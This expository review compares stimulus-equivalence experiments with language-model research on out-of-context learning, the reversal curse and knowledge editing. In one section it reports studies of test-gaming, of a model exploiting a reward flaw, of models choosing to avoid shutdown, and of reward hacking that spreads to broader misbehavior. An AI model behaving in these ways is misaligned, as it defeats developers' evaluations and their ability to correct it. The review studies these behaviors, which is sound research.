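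When Berglund and colleagues trained the model on 300 identical copies of each description, it passed at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training. They attribute the difference to errors in the automatic scoring. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, the pass rate rose to 17 percent. Kent's trouble with the slides was similar, in that learning carried over after varied training but not after repetition.

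An average of 17 percent is hard to interpret, because a model that imitated one chatbot perfectly and the other six hardly ever would score about the same. The comparison with recall is clearer. When Berglund and colleagues asked the models to state what a chatbot does, using prompts that weren't in the training text, even the smallest models scored close to the maximum. The models were worse at acting on the descriptions, though larger models did better. A recall test alone would have suggested that the models had learned everything they needed to act on the descriptions.

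A harder version resembles transfer of function. Some documents said that a company called Latent AI made Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt called for an answer from Latent's assistant without naming Pangolin. The best average over the seven chatbots was 9 percent, although GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one wording of the prompt.

*Latent learning* suggests that a chain of associations from the company to Pangolin and from Pangolin to German could be enough to explain this success. That may be how the model arrived at "German", but it doesn't fully explain why the model wrote in German instead of mentioning the language. The model already knew German before the experiment, so the test showed when it would use a skill, not whether it could acquire one from a description.

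### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". One of the places was Paris, but the training data did not include this key fact, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the place it helped to locate.

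When asked which city "City 50337" was, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time, averaged across the five places. They also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57 percent when the other options came from neighboring countries. This, too, resembles transfer of function, because the models gave some of the same answers for the new name that they already gave for Paris.

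A model might guess "Paris" for any unknown city, so Treutlein and colleagues estimated chance by checking how often the model gave the same answer about a different unknown city. The models consistently beat this baseline.

Other tasks used hidden arithmetic rules and biased coins. After training on single inputs and outputs of a function such as x + 14, models could often write out its definition and work backward from output to input. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't apply because the models could already invert simple functions. The models had much more trouble using two learned functions together. With coins, the models had to pool many flips to tell a 70 percent chance of heads from an 80 percent chance. In 22 of 24 cases, Treutlein and colleagues could tell from a GPT-3.5 model's answers which coin it had trained on, although the answers were not very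 accurate.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either put the training documents into one long prompt for Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them. The model could match nearly all the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiments to their descriptions when the documents were in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning.

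The second score is well below the 25 percent that guessing would give, since each question compared the right name with three wrong ones. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, and the right names had never appeared as answers. The score therefore reflects a bias toward familiar answers as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

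A test with nonsense words reduced this problem. The model learned sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then had to choose between "less" and "more" in the reversed sentence. The model still did better with the facts in its prompt, but by a smaller margin. It scored near chance before it had seen the facts, so the words alone did not reveal the answers.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave nonsense names to 110 real categories of animals and objects. In this test, fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals, possibly because other facts pointed to the same answers. For example, if a model is trained on the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, both can help it connect eagles with birds. *Latent learning*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, included a version in which the wrong answers came from the same part of the hierarchy as the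 right ones. This made such clues less helpful, and scores fell.

Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to write out the implications of the documents and added them to the training data, which improved fine-tuning. In many cases, fine-tuning then worked better than putting the documents in the prompt, but the resulting answers no longer count as derived, because the implications were in the training data.

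*Latent learning* also tests whether a model can use a fact it knows. It takes its name from experiments in which rats ignored food and water in a maze when they weren't hungry or thirsty, but ran straight to them later when they were. The language version used 4,096 codebooks, each listing which output symbol stands for each of 40 input symbols. The model trained on the codebooks and on messages encoded with them, but some entries were never used in the messages. It could recite these entries, and it could encode with them when the codebook was in the prompt. Without the codebook in the prompt, it scored close to zero on messages made up only of these entries.

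Putting the relevant list back in the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones, largely solved the problem, but only if the model had also trained on documents that contained both a list and a message encoded with it. Without such documents, the model got about 6 percent right. In a maze task closer to the one for rats, artificial agents had trouble finding objects they had often passed but never had to reach. Giving them records of relevant earlier runs helped, though they still did much worse than with familiar goals.

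Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite pattern. When they put up to 200 observations in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on the city task. The two results are compatible because reversing a fact takes only one statement, whereas locating a city requires combining many weak clues, which fine-tuning can do by adjusting the same stored value at each training step. GPT-3.5 also wasn't allowed to reason in writing, so its failure is weak evidence of what current models could do with the same observations.

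Models can also give up facts in the prompt more readily than facts learned through fine-tuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to treat any facts listed in its prompt as true, and compared it with models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The model trained to trust its prompt gave up the false facts more readily when a user argued with it over several turns.

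### Behaviors that come together

Training a model in one behavior can produce others that the training didn't target. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several cases. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code misbehaved in unrelated conversations, and models fine-tuned to use 19th-century bird names acted as if they lived in that century. In these cases the link between the behaviors came from the models' earlier training, so the experimenters couldn't control it.

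In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links themselves, which makes their experiment the closest parallel to transfer of function in language models. They first trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on 1,000 documents about an invented character with two behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of the first behavior only. Across three characters, the second behavior appeared in 23 to 93 percent of test answers. It never appeared in models trained only on the documents or only on the examples.

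The effect was also fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen on a similar behavior that the documents didn't link to the character, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the second behavior appeared at most 10 percent of the time. But one character's documents may have taught this distinction directly. That character likes owls and acacia trees, and the instructions for writing its documents included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Judging by their published instructions, the other two characters are better evidence.

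In a further experiment, Hahm and colleagues linked two behaviors through a third. They added documents about a second character who, like the first, discourages friendships, and who also recommends whisky. No document mentioned whisky together with the rubber-duck style. After fine-tuning on the duck style alone, Qwen recommended whisky in 64 percent of test answers. The figures for the other two characters were 71 and 100 percent. This is an A-to-C test with behaviors in place of syllables, and the scores are far higher than the 9 percent for two linked documents in the chatbot experiment.

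Hahm and colleagues compared these models with models trained without the documents or without the fine-tuning, but not with a model given only the second set of documents. If training on the duck style makes a model more likely to imitate any character described in its documents, it might recommend whisky without using the shared behavior. The specificity results make this less likely, but they come from models given documents about only one character.

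The models may have inferred the character from the behavior and then adopted its other traits. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies the first step, in which a model uses descriptions from its earlier training to make sense of behavior it sees later. When Hahm and colleagues only prompted Qwen to adopt the first behavior, the second behavior still appeared in about half of its answers.

### One set of facts, tested both ways

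Suppose a company called Dovrex makes an assistant called Pellim, which gives very long answers. An experimenter could teach and test these facts in either tradition:

| | Function test | Out-of-context test |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | Feedback teaches the learner to choose PELLIM when it sees DOVREX | Documents state that Dovrex makes Pellim |
| Second fact | Feedback teaches the learner to give long answers when it sees PELLIM | Other documents state that Pellim gives long answers |
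| Test | The learner sees DOVREX and a question | The prompt asks for an answer from Dovrex's assistant |
| Pass | A long answer | A long answer |

Both tests end with the same question but require different things of the learner. In the function test, it has already practiced giving long answers and has to extend the habit to a new cue. In the out-of-context test, it has only read about long answers and has to start giving them. A model could therefore pass the function test without being able to turn descriptions into behavior, and having that ability doesn't guarantee a pass, because the feedback contains no description of how DOVREX and PELLIM are related.

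To test transformation, the experimenter would add another assistant, Sarn, that is Pellim's opposite. Sarn's answers should then be shorter than usual. The chatbot and coupling experiments contain no such test, since they link things only by belonging together. (The in-prompt test that Raemaekers and colleagues suggested, with TOK as the opposite of GUK, would be one.)

The two traditions also differ in how they run their experiments:

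| | Equivalence and function tests | Out-of-context tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pairings, usually to a mastery criterion, then a response to one member | Many documents or examples, sometimes with a separate recall test |
| Test | Untaught pairings, or responses to other members | Answers or behavior in a new kind of prompt |
| Relations | Sameness, opposition, more and less, among others | Mostly identity and membership, plus a few numerical relations |
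| Chance | The number of choices, or a class without the trained response | An untrained model, shuffled questions, or a model that skipped a training stage |
| Prior knowledge | Meaningless stimuli, often paired at random | Invented names, though often with familiar behaviors |
| Conduct or recall | Matching shows only relations, while function tests show conduct | Conduct in the chatbot and coupling experiments, mostly answers about facts elsewhere |

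Using meaningless stimuli doesn't rule out the effects of earlier learning if the response already has meaning for the learner. A model that can't answer in German will fail the Pangolin test however well it has learned the description, and one that often gives long answers will seem to pass the Dovrex test. In these tests, the model's score before it is trained on the descriptions is a better measure of chance than any calculation from the number of options.

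The equivalence tests are better at locating a failure. If a model doesn't answer at length for Dovrex, it may not know who makes Pellim, may not know how Pellim answers, or may know both and not act on them. Testing the trained pairings and each derived one separately would distinguish these cases. Equivalence experimenters also routinely include a second class, which shows whether a response has spread to things it shouldn't. The out-of-context tests can detect a model that knows a description perfectly but doesn't follow it, which matching can't. They can also detect a change in behavior that nobody taught or rewarded.

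### When the documents are about AI

AI safety researchers are interested in that second possibility. A model's training data includes papers about how companies test models, and Berglund and colleagues were concerned that a model might use this information to behave well during a test and differently afterward. They demonstrated a related problem on a small scale, in which a model uses information from its training data to exploit a flaw in its own training. They trained a Llama model with seven billion weights to write film reviews by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A positive review received up to one point, but any answer in German received ten. After 500 training steps, a model previously trained on text about Pangolin answered in German 88 percent of the time, while one without that training never learned to get the extra points.

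Treutlein and colleagues were concerned that a developer might remove dangerous information from the training data, only for the model to work it out from scattered hints. Their tasks are far simpler than inferring dangerous information, and they say the models they tested were unlikely to do that in practice.

Descriptions of AI in general may also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave the models situations in which an AI assistant could either act as its developers intend or pursue another goal, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the other goal.

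| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents (%) | Questions without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Guessing between two options would give 50 percent, so the first row is no evidence that ordinary models lean toward misbehavior. The drop in the last row is striking, but for each question in the first column, Tice and colleagues had added about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, so the models had almost seen the answers in training. The second column doesn't have this problem, and the drop there is nearly as large.

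Part of the difference remained after further training turned the raw models into assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so bad descriptions don't necessarily do lasting harm. All these figures come from choices between two written options, which test behavior more directly than a question about Pangolin's language does, but less directly than Pangolin's actual answers do.

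Developers can't count on a model to disregard documents that look unreliable. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training documents implant a false fact more effectively when they agree with one another and state the fact directly. It also reports that realism matters much less and that the apparent credibility of the sources has little effect. Models can still learn from training which sources to trust. In another of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, two invented news outlets disagreed about what various chatbots do, and other training text showed which outlet was usually right. When one outlet was right 75 percent of the time, the model's responses matched its claims for 92 percent of new chatbots.

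A model's later behavior can also differ from what its stated beliefs would suggest. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes begin to misbehave more broadly. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe it favorably, but they still misbehaved broadly once they had learned to exploit their tasks. Telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable while it was learning to exploit its tasks did prevent the broader misbehavior.

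Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably add new associations but don't easily override old ones. That would explain why Hahm and colleagues' links worked so well, since nothing in the models' earlier training connected rubber ducks with friendship. Similarly, people may be less likely to form a class that combines flowers with unpleasant stimuli than one that combines them with pleasant stimuli, according to *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences*.

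## Changing a trained relation: class reversal and knowledge editing

Most of the facts in these experiments were new to the learner, but developers often need to change something a model already knows. If regulators withdraw the alcohol warning for the drug in the earlier example, the model should also stop warning people who know the drug by its brand name. Behavior analysts have studied such changes since the 1970s by retraining pairings in classes that people have already formed. AI researchers study them as knowledge editing, changing one fact in a model while leaving the rest alone.

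### Retraining one pairing

In *Reversal of equivalence relations*, Smeets, Akpinar and colleagues (2003) taught children and adults two classes of three stimuli. Participants learned to choose B1 over B2 and C1 over C2 when shown a red patch (A1), and to choose B2 and C2 when shown a green patch (A2). After they passed tests of the untaught pairings, the experimenters swapped the C choices, so that C2 was now correct for A1 and C1 for A2, but left the B choices unchanged. Behavior analysts call this swap of correct answers a reversal, which is different from asking a question backward.

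If the untaught answers depend on the trained pairings, some of them should now change:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A to B (trained, unchanged) | A1 → B1 | A1 → B1 |
| A to C (retrained) | A1 → C1 | A1 → C2 |
| B to A (symmetry) | B1 → A1 | B1 → A1 |
| C to A (symmetry) | C1 → A1 | C1 → A2 |
| B to C (symmetry and transitivity) | B1 → C1 | B1 → C2 |

With only two choices, the score also shows how a person failed. A score near zero on the new answers means the person has kept the old class, and a score near 50 percent means they follow neither the old class nor the new one.

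In earlier experiments by Pilgrim and Galizio, people switched their C-to-A answers (symmetry) but often kept their old B-to-C answers (transitivity). Those who kept them matched C2 with A1 and A1 with B1, but still matched B1 with C1. Some researchers concluded that a derived relation of this kind becomes independent of the training that produced it.

Smeets and colleagues rarely saw this split. In their first four experiments, all 36 participants switched on symmetry and 33 also switched on B to C. Three further experiments followed Pilgrim and Galizio's procedure more closely, and with the retraining described above, all 15 participants switched on symmetry and 13 on B to C. One of the other two explained that he answered the B-to-C tests as before because he never got feedback on them, whereas he sometimes did on the symmetry tests. He seems to have thought that the new rule applied only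 to tests with feedback.

In another kind of retraining, participants chose between B1 and C1, two members of the same old class. Six of seven switched classes on both the symmetry and transitivity tests when testing began after the retraining was complete, but only one of eight did when testing and retraining overlapped. The others kept the old classes on both tests, so even with this retraining, no participant switched on only one test.

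The earlier split may therefore be partly due to procedure. Pilgrim and Galizio repeated their tests until answers had been stable for at least eight sessions, and only then changed the training. By then, B1 to C1 may have been a practiced answer that people no longer had to derive. Reviewing the trained pairings before the test also seems to help classes rearrange. Garotti and de Rose found that classes always rearranged when people did this review, and didn't when they skipped it.

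Folsta and de Rose (2007), in *Rearrangement of Equivalence Classes After Reversal of a Single Baseline Relation*, asked whether larger classes resist change. Six students formed classes of four (A to D). Six others extended theirs to eight by learning to match D to E, and H to E, F and G. After the experimenters swapped the A-to-D pairings, four students in the first group rearranged their classes completely, compared with one in the second. A difference at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the comparison between groups is weak evidence. The results within the second group are more convincing. The other five students all reversed their D-to-A pairings, and four of them also reversed the other pairings within the original four letters, but none reversed the pairings between those letters and the newer ones.

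Two of the five also reversed their answers on the D-to-E trials, although nobody had retrained those. This makes their answers consistent, because if A1 now goes with D2, and D2 with E1, then A1 still belongs with E1 and everything connected to it. A changed relation doesn't by itself determine what else should change, which is also a problem for tests of edited models.

### Edits and the questions that follow them

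AI researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, as in (Paris, capital of, France → England). Many edits are deliberately false, so that a right answer can't come from something the model had already read. Researchers usually report three measures:

- Success is whether the model's most probable answer to the edited question is the new object.
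- Paraphrase is whether it gives the new object when the question has different wording.
- Locality is whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same.

Some methods edit a fact by fine-tuning the model. Others, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, calculate a change to the weights of the layers that seem to store the fact. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, so any test of it is an in-context test.

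All three measures could be perfect while everything that depends on the fact stayed the same. Three benchmarks check for this.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata facts and handwritten rules about what follows from them. One edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then answer that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and that Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still answer that Prince's real sister is his sister.

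It is harder to say whether Prince's mother should change. Cohen and colleagues list her identity among the facts that should stay the same, but they also give a rule that siblings have the same mother, under which Prince would now have Carminowe's mother. Either answer is defensible, depending on which old fact one gives up, as with the two students who changed D to E.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests chains of two to four facts. One item changes the creator of the film "WALL-E" to James Watt and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The answer should change from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing, because the University of Glasgow employed Watt.

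In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) use BAKE to test whether edits also hold in the reverse direction. After the edit that makes Paris the capital of England, they ask the model what the capital of England is and whether Paris is the capital of England. For relations with many right answers, such as the books an author wrote, they ask only the yes-or-no question.

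### One edit through every test

The questions below use the Paris edit to illustrate how the tests relate to derived relations. The first five follow BAKE's own item, and the rest apply the other two benchmarks' methods to the same edit.

| Item type | Question | Answer after the edit | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Paris is the capital of which country? | England | None (the retrained relation itself) |
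| Paraphrase | Paris is the political center of which country? | England | None |
| Locality | In which country is the Palace of Versailles? | France | None |
| Reverse question (BAKE) | What is the capital of England? | Paris | Mutual entailment |
| Reverse judgment (BAKE) | Is Paris the capital of England? | Yes | Mutual entailment |
| Logical generalization (RippleEdits) | Is Paris in the United Kingdom? | Yes | Transitivity |
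| Compositionality I (RippleEdits) | What is the currency of the country whose capital is Paris? | Pound | Combinatorial entailment |
| Compositionality II (RippleEdits) | The Louvre is in the capital of which country? | England | Combinatorial entailment |
| Subject aliasing (RippleEdits) | The City of Light is the capital of which country? | England | Transformation of function |
| Preservation (RippleEdits) | None, since a city is normally the capital of one country | | None |
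| Relation specificity (RippleEdits) | Which river flows through Paris? | Seine | None |
| Multi-hop question (MQuAKE) | What is the currency of the country whose capital has the Louvre? | Pound | Combinatorial entailment |

Logical generalization covers several relations. The Paris question tests transitivity, assuming that a capital lies in its country. The Prince and Carminowe example tests symmetry, because "sibling" holds in both directions. The two compositionality tests differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the first, the model starts with the edited fact, which leads to England, and then has to recall something it already knew about England. In the second, it has to get from the Louvre to Paris before using the edited fact to answer "England".

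Of the benchmarks' tests, aliasing comes closest to transformation of function, since an answer trained for one name should carry over to another name for the same thing. But it still only involves answering a factual question. A stricter test would be to have the edited model book a hotel in the English capital and see whether it chooses one in Paris. None of the benchmarks tests reflexivity.

The items without a counterpart mostly check for damage, much as the unchanged A-to-B trials do in a reversal experiment. But they can also penalize a fairly sensible inference. Versailles is just outside Paris, so a model edited to place Paris in England might place Versailles there too, and it would lose a point for doing so.

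### Results, old and new

In the original experiments, edited models recalled the new facts but made little use of them. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, answered 40.5 percent of the multi-hop questions before editing and 7.4 percent after edits with ROME. The edited model could recall every fact in the chain for 84.6 percent of the items, but letting it write out its reasoning raised its multi-hop score only to 19.9 percent. On RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues found that in-context editing beat ROME by 29 points on a small Llama model.

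Some early MQuAKE scores need correcting. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that, in a widely used set of 3,000 items, edits from other items made 998 of the answers wrong. These errors affect scores when researchers apply all the edits at once. Zhong and colleagues fixed the set in September 2024.

An updated version of the BAKE study includes newer methods and models. These are scores in percent for models with eight billion weights:

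| Model and method | Edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3, fact in the prompt | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3, ROME | 98.1 | 0.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3, fact in the prompt | 97.7 | 48.2 | 74.2 |

The reverse questions show the same failure as the reversal curse. With most methods that did not change the prompt, editing Llama 3 didn't even make the right reverse answer more probable. The judgment scores look better, but the right answer is always "yes", so an edit that only made the model more likely to say "yes" would also raise them. A fair test would include questions whose answer is "no", such as whether the capital of England is some third city.

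On RippleEdits, putting the new fact in the prompt still works best. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that retrieval, which looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt, scored 0.44 on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME.

*SUIT* (2025) breaks down AlphaEdit's performance on 100 edits of well-known subjects. AlphaEdit scored 1.00 on aliases, 0.48 on compositionality I, 0.21 on logical generalization and 0.00 on compositionality II. The zero may be another case of depth-local storage, because AlphaEdit writes the new fact into early layers and a question such as "The Louvre is in the capital of which country?" doesn't name Paris. The six scores average 0.55, more than three times the other AlphaEdit result, so the results evidently depend heavily on the choice of questions and scoring.

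One such choice is which edits to count. RippleEdits scores only edits that succeeded. According to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edits to multi-token names often fail that check, so a weaker method may be scored on an easier set of edits. The standard of success varies too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4 percent relative gain over the best earlier method on MQuAKE, but a model passes there if it assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would answer with something else.

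*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) separates MQuAKE questions by the position of the edited fact. Suppose an edit makes Lena Hart a citizen of Japan. If the answer to a question is "Japan", fine-tuning has trained the model to say it, and fine-tuned models got 81 to 89 percent of such questions right. If the question asks for the head of state of her country, the model has to use Japan as an intermediate step, and fine-tuned models got only about 30 percent right. The first kind made up 241 of the 300 items that Shi used to test Qwen2.5, so an overall score can hide low accuracy on the second kind.

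Shi then looked at what the model represents when it reads "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The measure was

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the model's internal state at the end of that phrase and e is its state when it reads the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. A value of zero would mean that the two are identical. At the layer where the model finishes using the country to find the head of state, the typical value was 0.70 before editing and 0.79 after fine-tuning. The model had learned to say "Japan", but the phrase had come no closer to meaning Japan. When Shi replaced h with e, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version rose from at most 28 percent to about 54 percent, so the model could still take the second step.

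Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds this distance to the quantity that training reduces, along with a term that holds a few other subjects in place. These are the results for Qwen2.5 in percent:

| Method | Questions that use the new fact as a step | Other subjects, same relation | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54 | | |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 66 | 92 |

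The last two columns cover facts the model knew before the edit. After fine-tuning on one person's citizenship, it got fewer than half of the comparable facts about other people right. That also casts some doubt on the 81 to 89 percent, because a model that says "Japan" too often will do well whenever the answer is Japan. LEGIBLE did much less damage, but the model still lost a third of the comparable facts.

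### Competition with what the model already knew

An edited fact competes with what the model already knows. Before a BAKE edit, the experimenters check that the model knows the old reverse answer, so a model that learns that Paris is the capital of England has already learned to answer "London" when asked for England's capital. The consequences of the edit also compete with older knowledge. The model has read that the Louvre is in France in many texts that have nothing to do with capitals, and changing what it stores about Paris may not affect what it learned from them. A model has no such earlier knowledge of nonsense syllables, so a failure with them can't be due to this competition.

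People face similar competition when the stimuli are familiar. In *Social categorization and stimulus equivalence* (1991), Watt, Keenan and colleagues taught students in Northern Ireland to match Catholic names with nonsense syllables, and the syllables with Protestant symbols. When the students then saw a Protestant symbol, many chose a Protestant name that hadn't appeared in training over the Catholic name linked to the symbol by a syllable.

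There is some evidence that competition from old knowledge also hurts edited models. After editing with ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8 percent on logical generalization for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones. Wikidata lists about nine times as many facts about the popular subjects, so the model probably had more old knowledge to overcome. Xu and colleagues found that when Llama 3 had the edit in its prompt and still got the reverse question wrong, it usually gave the original answer.

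But competition from earlier facts can't be the main reason models fail reverse questions, because models also scored close to zero in reverse on invented celebrities, who had no earlier facts. The two-hop results suggest something similar. Llama 3 8B combined new facts about people like Nadia with real ones only about a third of the time, although it had never learned another favorite programming language for Nadia. That rate is close to the 30 percent for Shi's edited facts, though the questions were different.

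Old answers also make up a minority of the errors in RippleEdits. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of several model and method combinations, and the old answer accounted for 10 to 32 percent of each set. The rest were refusals to answer, wrong names and unrelated text. Competition from the old answer may more often determine which wrong answer a model gives than whether it gets the question wrong.

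Real facts are better for a developer testing whether an update will work, because a deployed model will also know the old facts. They also let the experimenter ask about consequences that the model could already work out before the edit. Nonsense facts are better for testing whether a model can derive relations at all, but a test that uses only new facts leaves out the hardest part of an update, removing the old answer.

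### What a reversal experiment could add

In class reversal, the experimenter teaches both the old relation and the new one, and so knows exactly how much the learner has to unlearn. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) partly follows this approach by editing models trained on synthetic facts.

For a language model, the pairings should form a linear series, so that the test doesn't require the model to reverse a trained pairing. The experimenter would teach the model to match A1 to B1 and B1 to C1, teach a second class the same way (A2 to B2 and B2 to C2), and test which C item the model matches to A1. The experimenter would then retrain the model to match A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, and repeat the test. The correct answer for A1 should change from C1 to C2.

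Testing the model before the change matters because if it never got from A1 to C1, its later answers can't show whether the edit carried over. RippleEdits leaves out questions that the model couldn't answer beforehand, but when the facts are real, the model may have recalled those earlier answers rather than derived them. With invented pairings, the model has to derive the right answer before the change, unless it can get it by elimination.

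A second version of the training could also state the link from A1 to C1 directly, as ordinary text does with the consequences of real facts. If the model switched to C2 in the first version but kept C1 in the second, the stored consequence would explain the failure to update. Varying how often the training repeats the direct link would show how much repetition it takes to block the update. This would also test the suspicion that Pilgrim and Galizio's participants kept their B-to-C answers because they had practiced them.

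The last step would be to retrain A1 to B1 and test again. Returning to the original conditions is a standard control in behavior analysis, but none of the three editing benchmarks includes it. If the model again answers C1 for A1, the derived relation depends on the trained one. Retraining would also show whether the damage that Shi measured is permanent. A model that had lost facts about other people's citizenship might recover them when Lena Hart's original citizenship was retrained, which would suggest that the edit had suppressed those facts without erasing them.

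The same design works for behavior. *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories* describes how a learner that treats several stimuli alike can learn a new consequence for one and apply it to the others. To test this in the drug model, a developer could remove the alcohol warning for the generic name only, then check whether the model still warns a user who mentions the brand.

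## What a pass or a failure supports, and how to build a sound test

Suppose the developer runs that check and finds that the model has also stopped warning users who mention the brand. That one result doesn't establish that the model generalizes relations, and if the model had kept warning them, that wouldn't establish that it can't. According to *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), the validity of a test depends on the inferences people draw from its scores, so the same test can support one conclusion and not another.

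The argument from a pass to "the model generalizes relations" has four premises:

- The model never trained on the tested pairing.
- No simpler rule gives the same answers.
- The model still passes when the format changes.
- The score predicts how the model generalizes on other tasks.

Other language model benchmarks also need this kind of support. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 of them, found widespread gaps in the case that they measure what they are meant to.

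### Whether the pairing was new

This premise is fairly easy to check for fine-tuning, because the experimenter wrote the training text and can search it for passages containing both members of a tested pairing. The search should cover the text as the model receives it. Training software often joins short texts into one long sequence to save computing time, which could put "ZID goes with CUG" next to "CUG goes with VEK".

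The original training text is much harder to search, so experimenters use nonsense words. The test items are then unlikely to appear in that text, but the paradigm may, because papers on stimulus equivalence have described the same kind of trial for decades, often with the expected answers. When Raemaekers and colleagues submitted their study of four language models, a reviewer objected that nonsense words prevent word-for-word overlap with the training data but not "structural leakage". The researchers accepted the point and added a warning that the models might succeed because the problems resemble ones in their training.

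How much earlier practice matters depends on the claim. If relational frame theory is right, children also learn to derive relations by practicing on many similar problems, so such practice doesn't show that a model isn't deriving them. But a model might recognize the test and give the textbook answer without treating facts from elsewhere the same way.

A test can check for habit by using a relation for which the textbook answer is wrong. Suppose the pairings record which runner hands the baton to which. Zid hands it to Cug and Cug hands it to Vek, but Zid doesn't hand it to Vek. If the model matches Zid with Vek even though "none of these" is an option, it is probably applying a habit.

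A more thorough check uses invented relations. Three made-up relation words can combine in nine ways, and if each combination can produce any of the three relations, there are 3⁹, or 19,683, possible derivation tables. The experimenter can pick one at random, teach it with examples, and test the model on new syllables. Although the model's training data may include tasks of this kind, it is very unlikely to include that table.

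### Simpler rules and other formats

Simple rules other than elimination can also pass for relational ability. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from animal research. Psychologists had used relational matching-to-sample to decide which animals can reason about "same" and "different". Mike Young and colleagues then showed that some animals solved the task by responding to entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of items is. An animal that picks whichever set is as mixed as the sample will choose correctly, whether or not it understands "same" and "different".

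Nobody has a complete list of such rules, so no test can exclude them all. But an experimenter can name the likely ones in advance, calculate what each would score, and choose a design in which they score poorly. A pass is then evidence that the model is not using those rules.

Changing the test format also helps, since many simple rules work in only one format. If a model passes with answer options but fails without them, the pass is evidence only that it can recognize the right answer in a list.

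### Whether the score predicts anything else

This premise matters most to someone who wants to know how a model will behave, and it has the least support. None of the studies described so far tests whether a language model's score on untaught pairings predicts how well it generalizes on a different task.

There is some indirect evidence for people. Raemaekers and colleagues cite research suggesting that scores on similar problems with nonsense words can stand in for a measure of intellectual ability, and that training on such problems can improve that ability. But a test that is informative about people may not be informative about models. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes a study in which language models' high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well they handled real clinical records. People who pass such an exam presumably also have other skills that a doctor needs,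 but a model can pass without having them.

Success on one kind of relational problem doesn't guarantee success on another either. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (2025) tested models on combining spatial and temporal relations. Reasoning models generally beat ordinary language models when a single path of relations led to the answer, but they struggled when a problem had several paths. After linear-series training, only one path connects any two stimuli in a class, so even a perfect equivalence score would be weak evidence that a model can solve problems with several paths.

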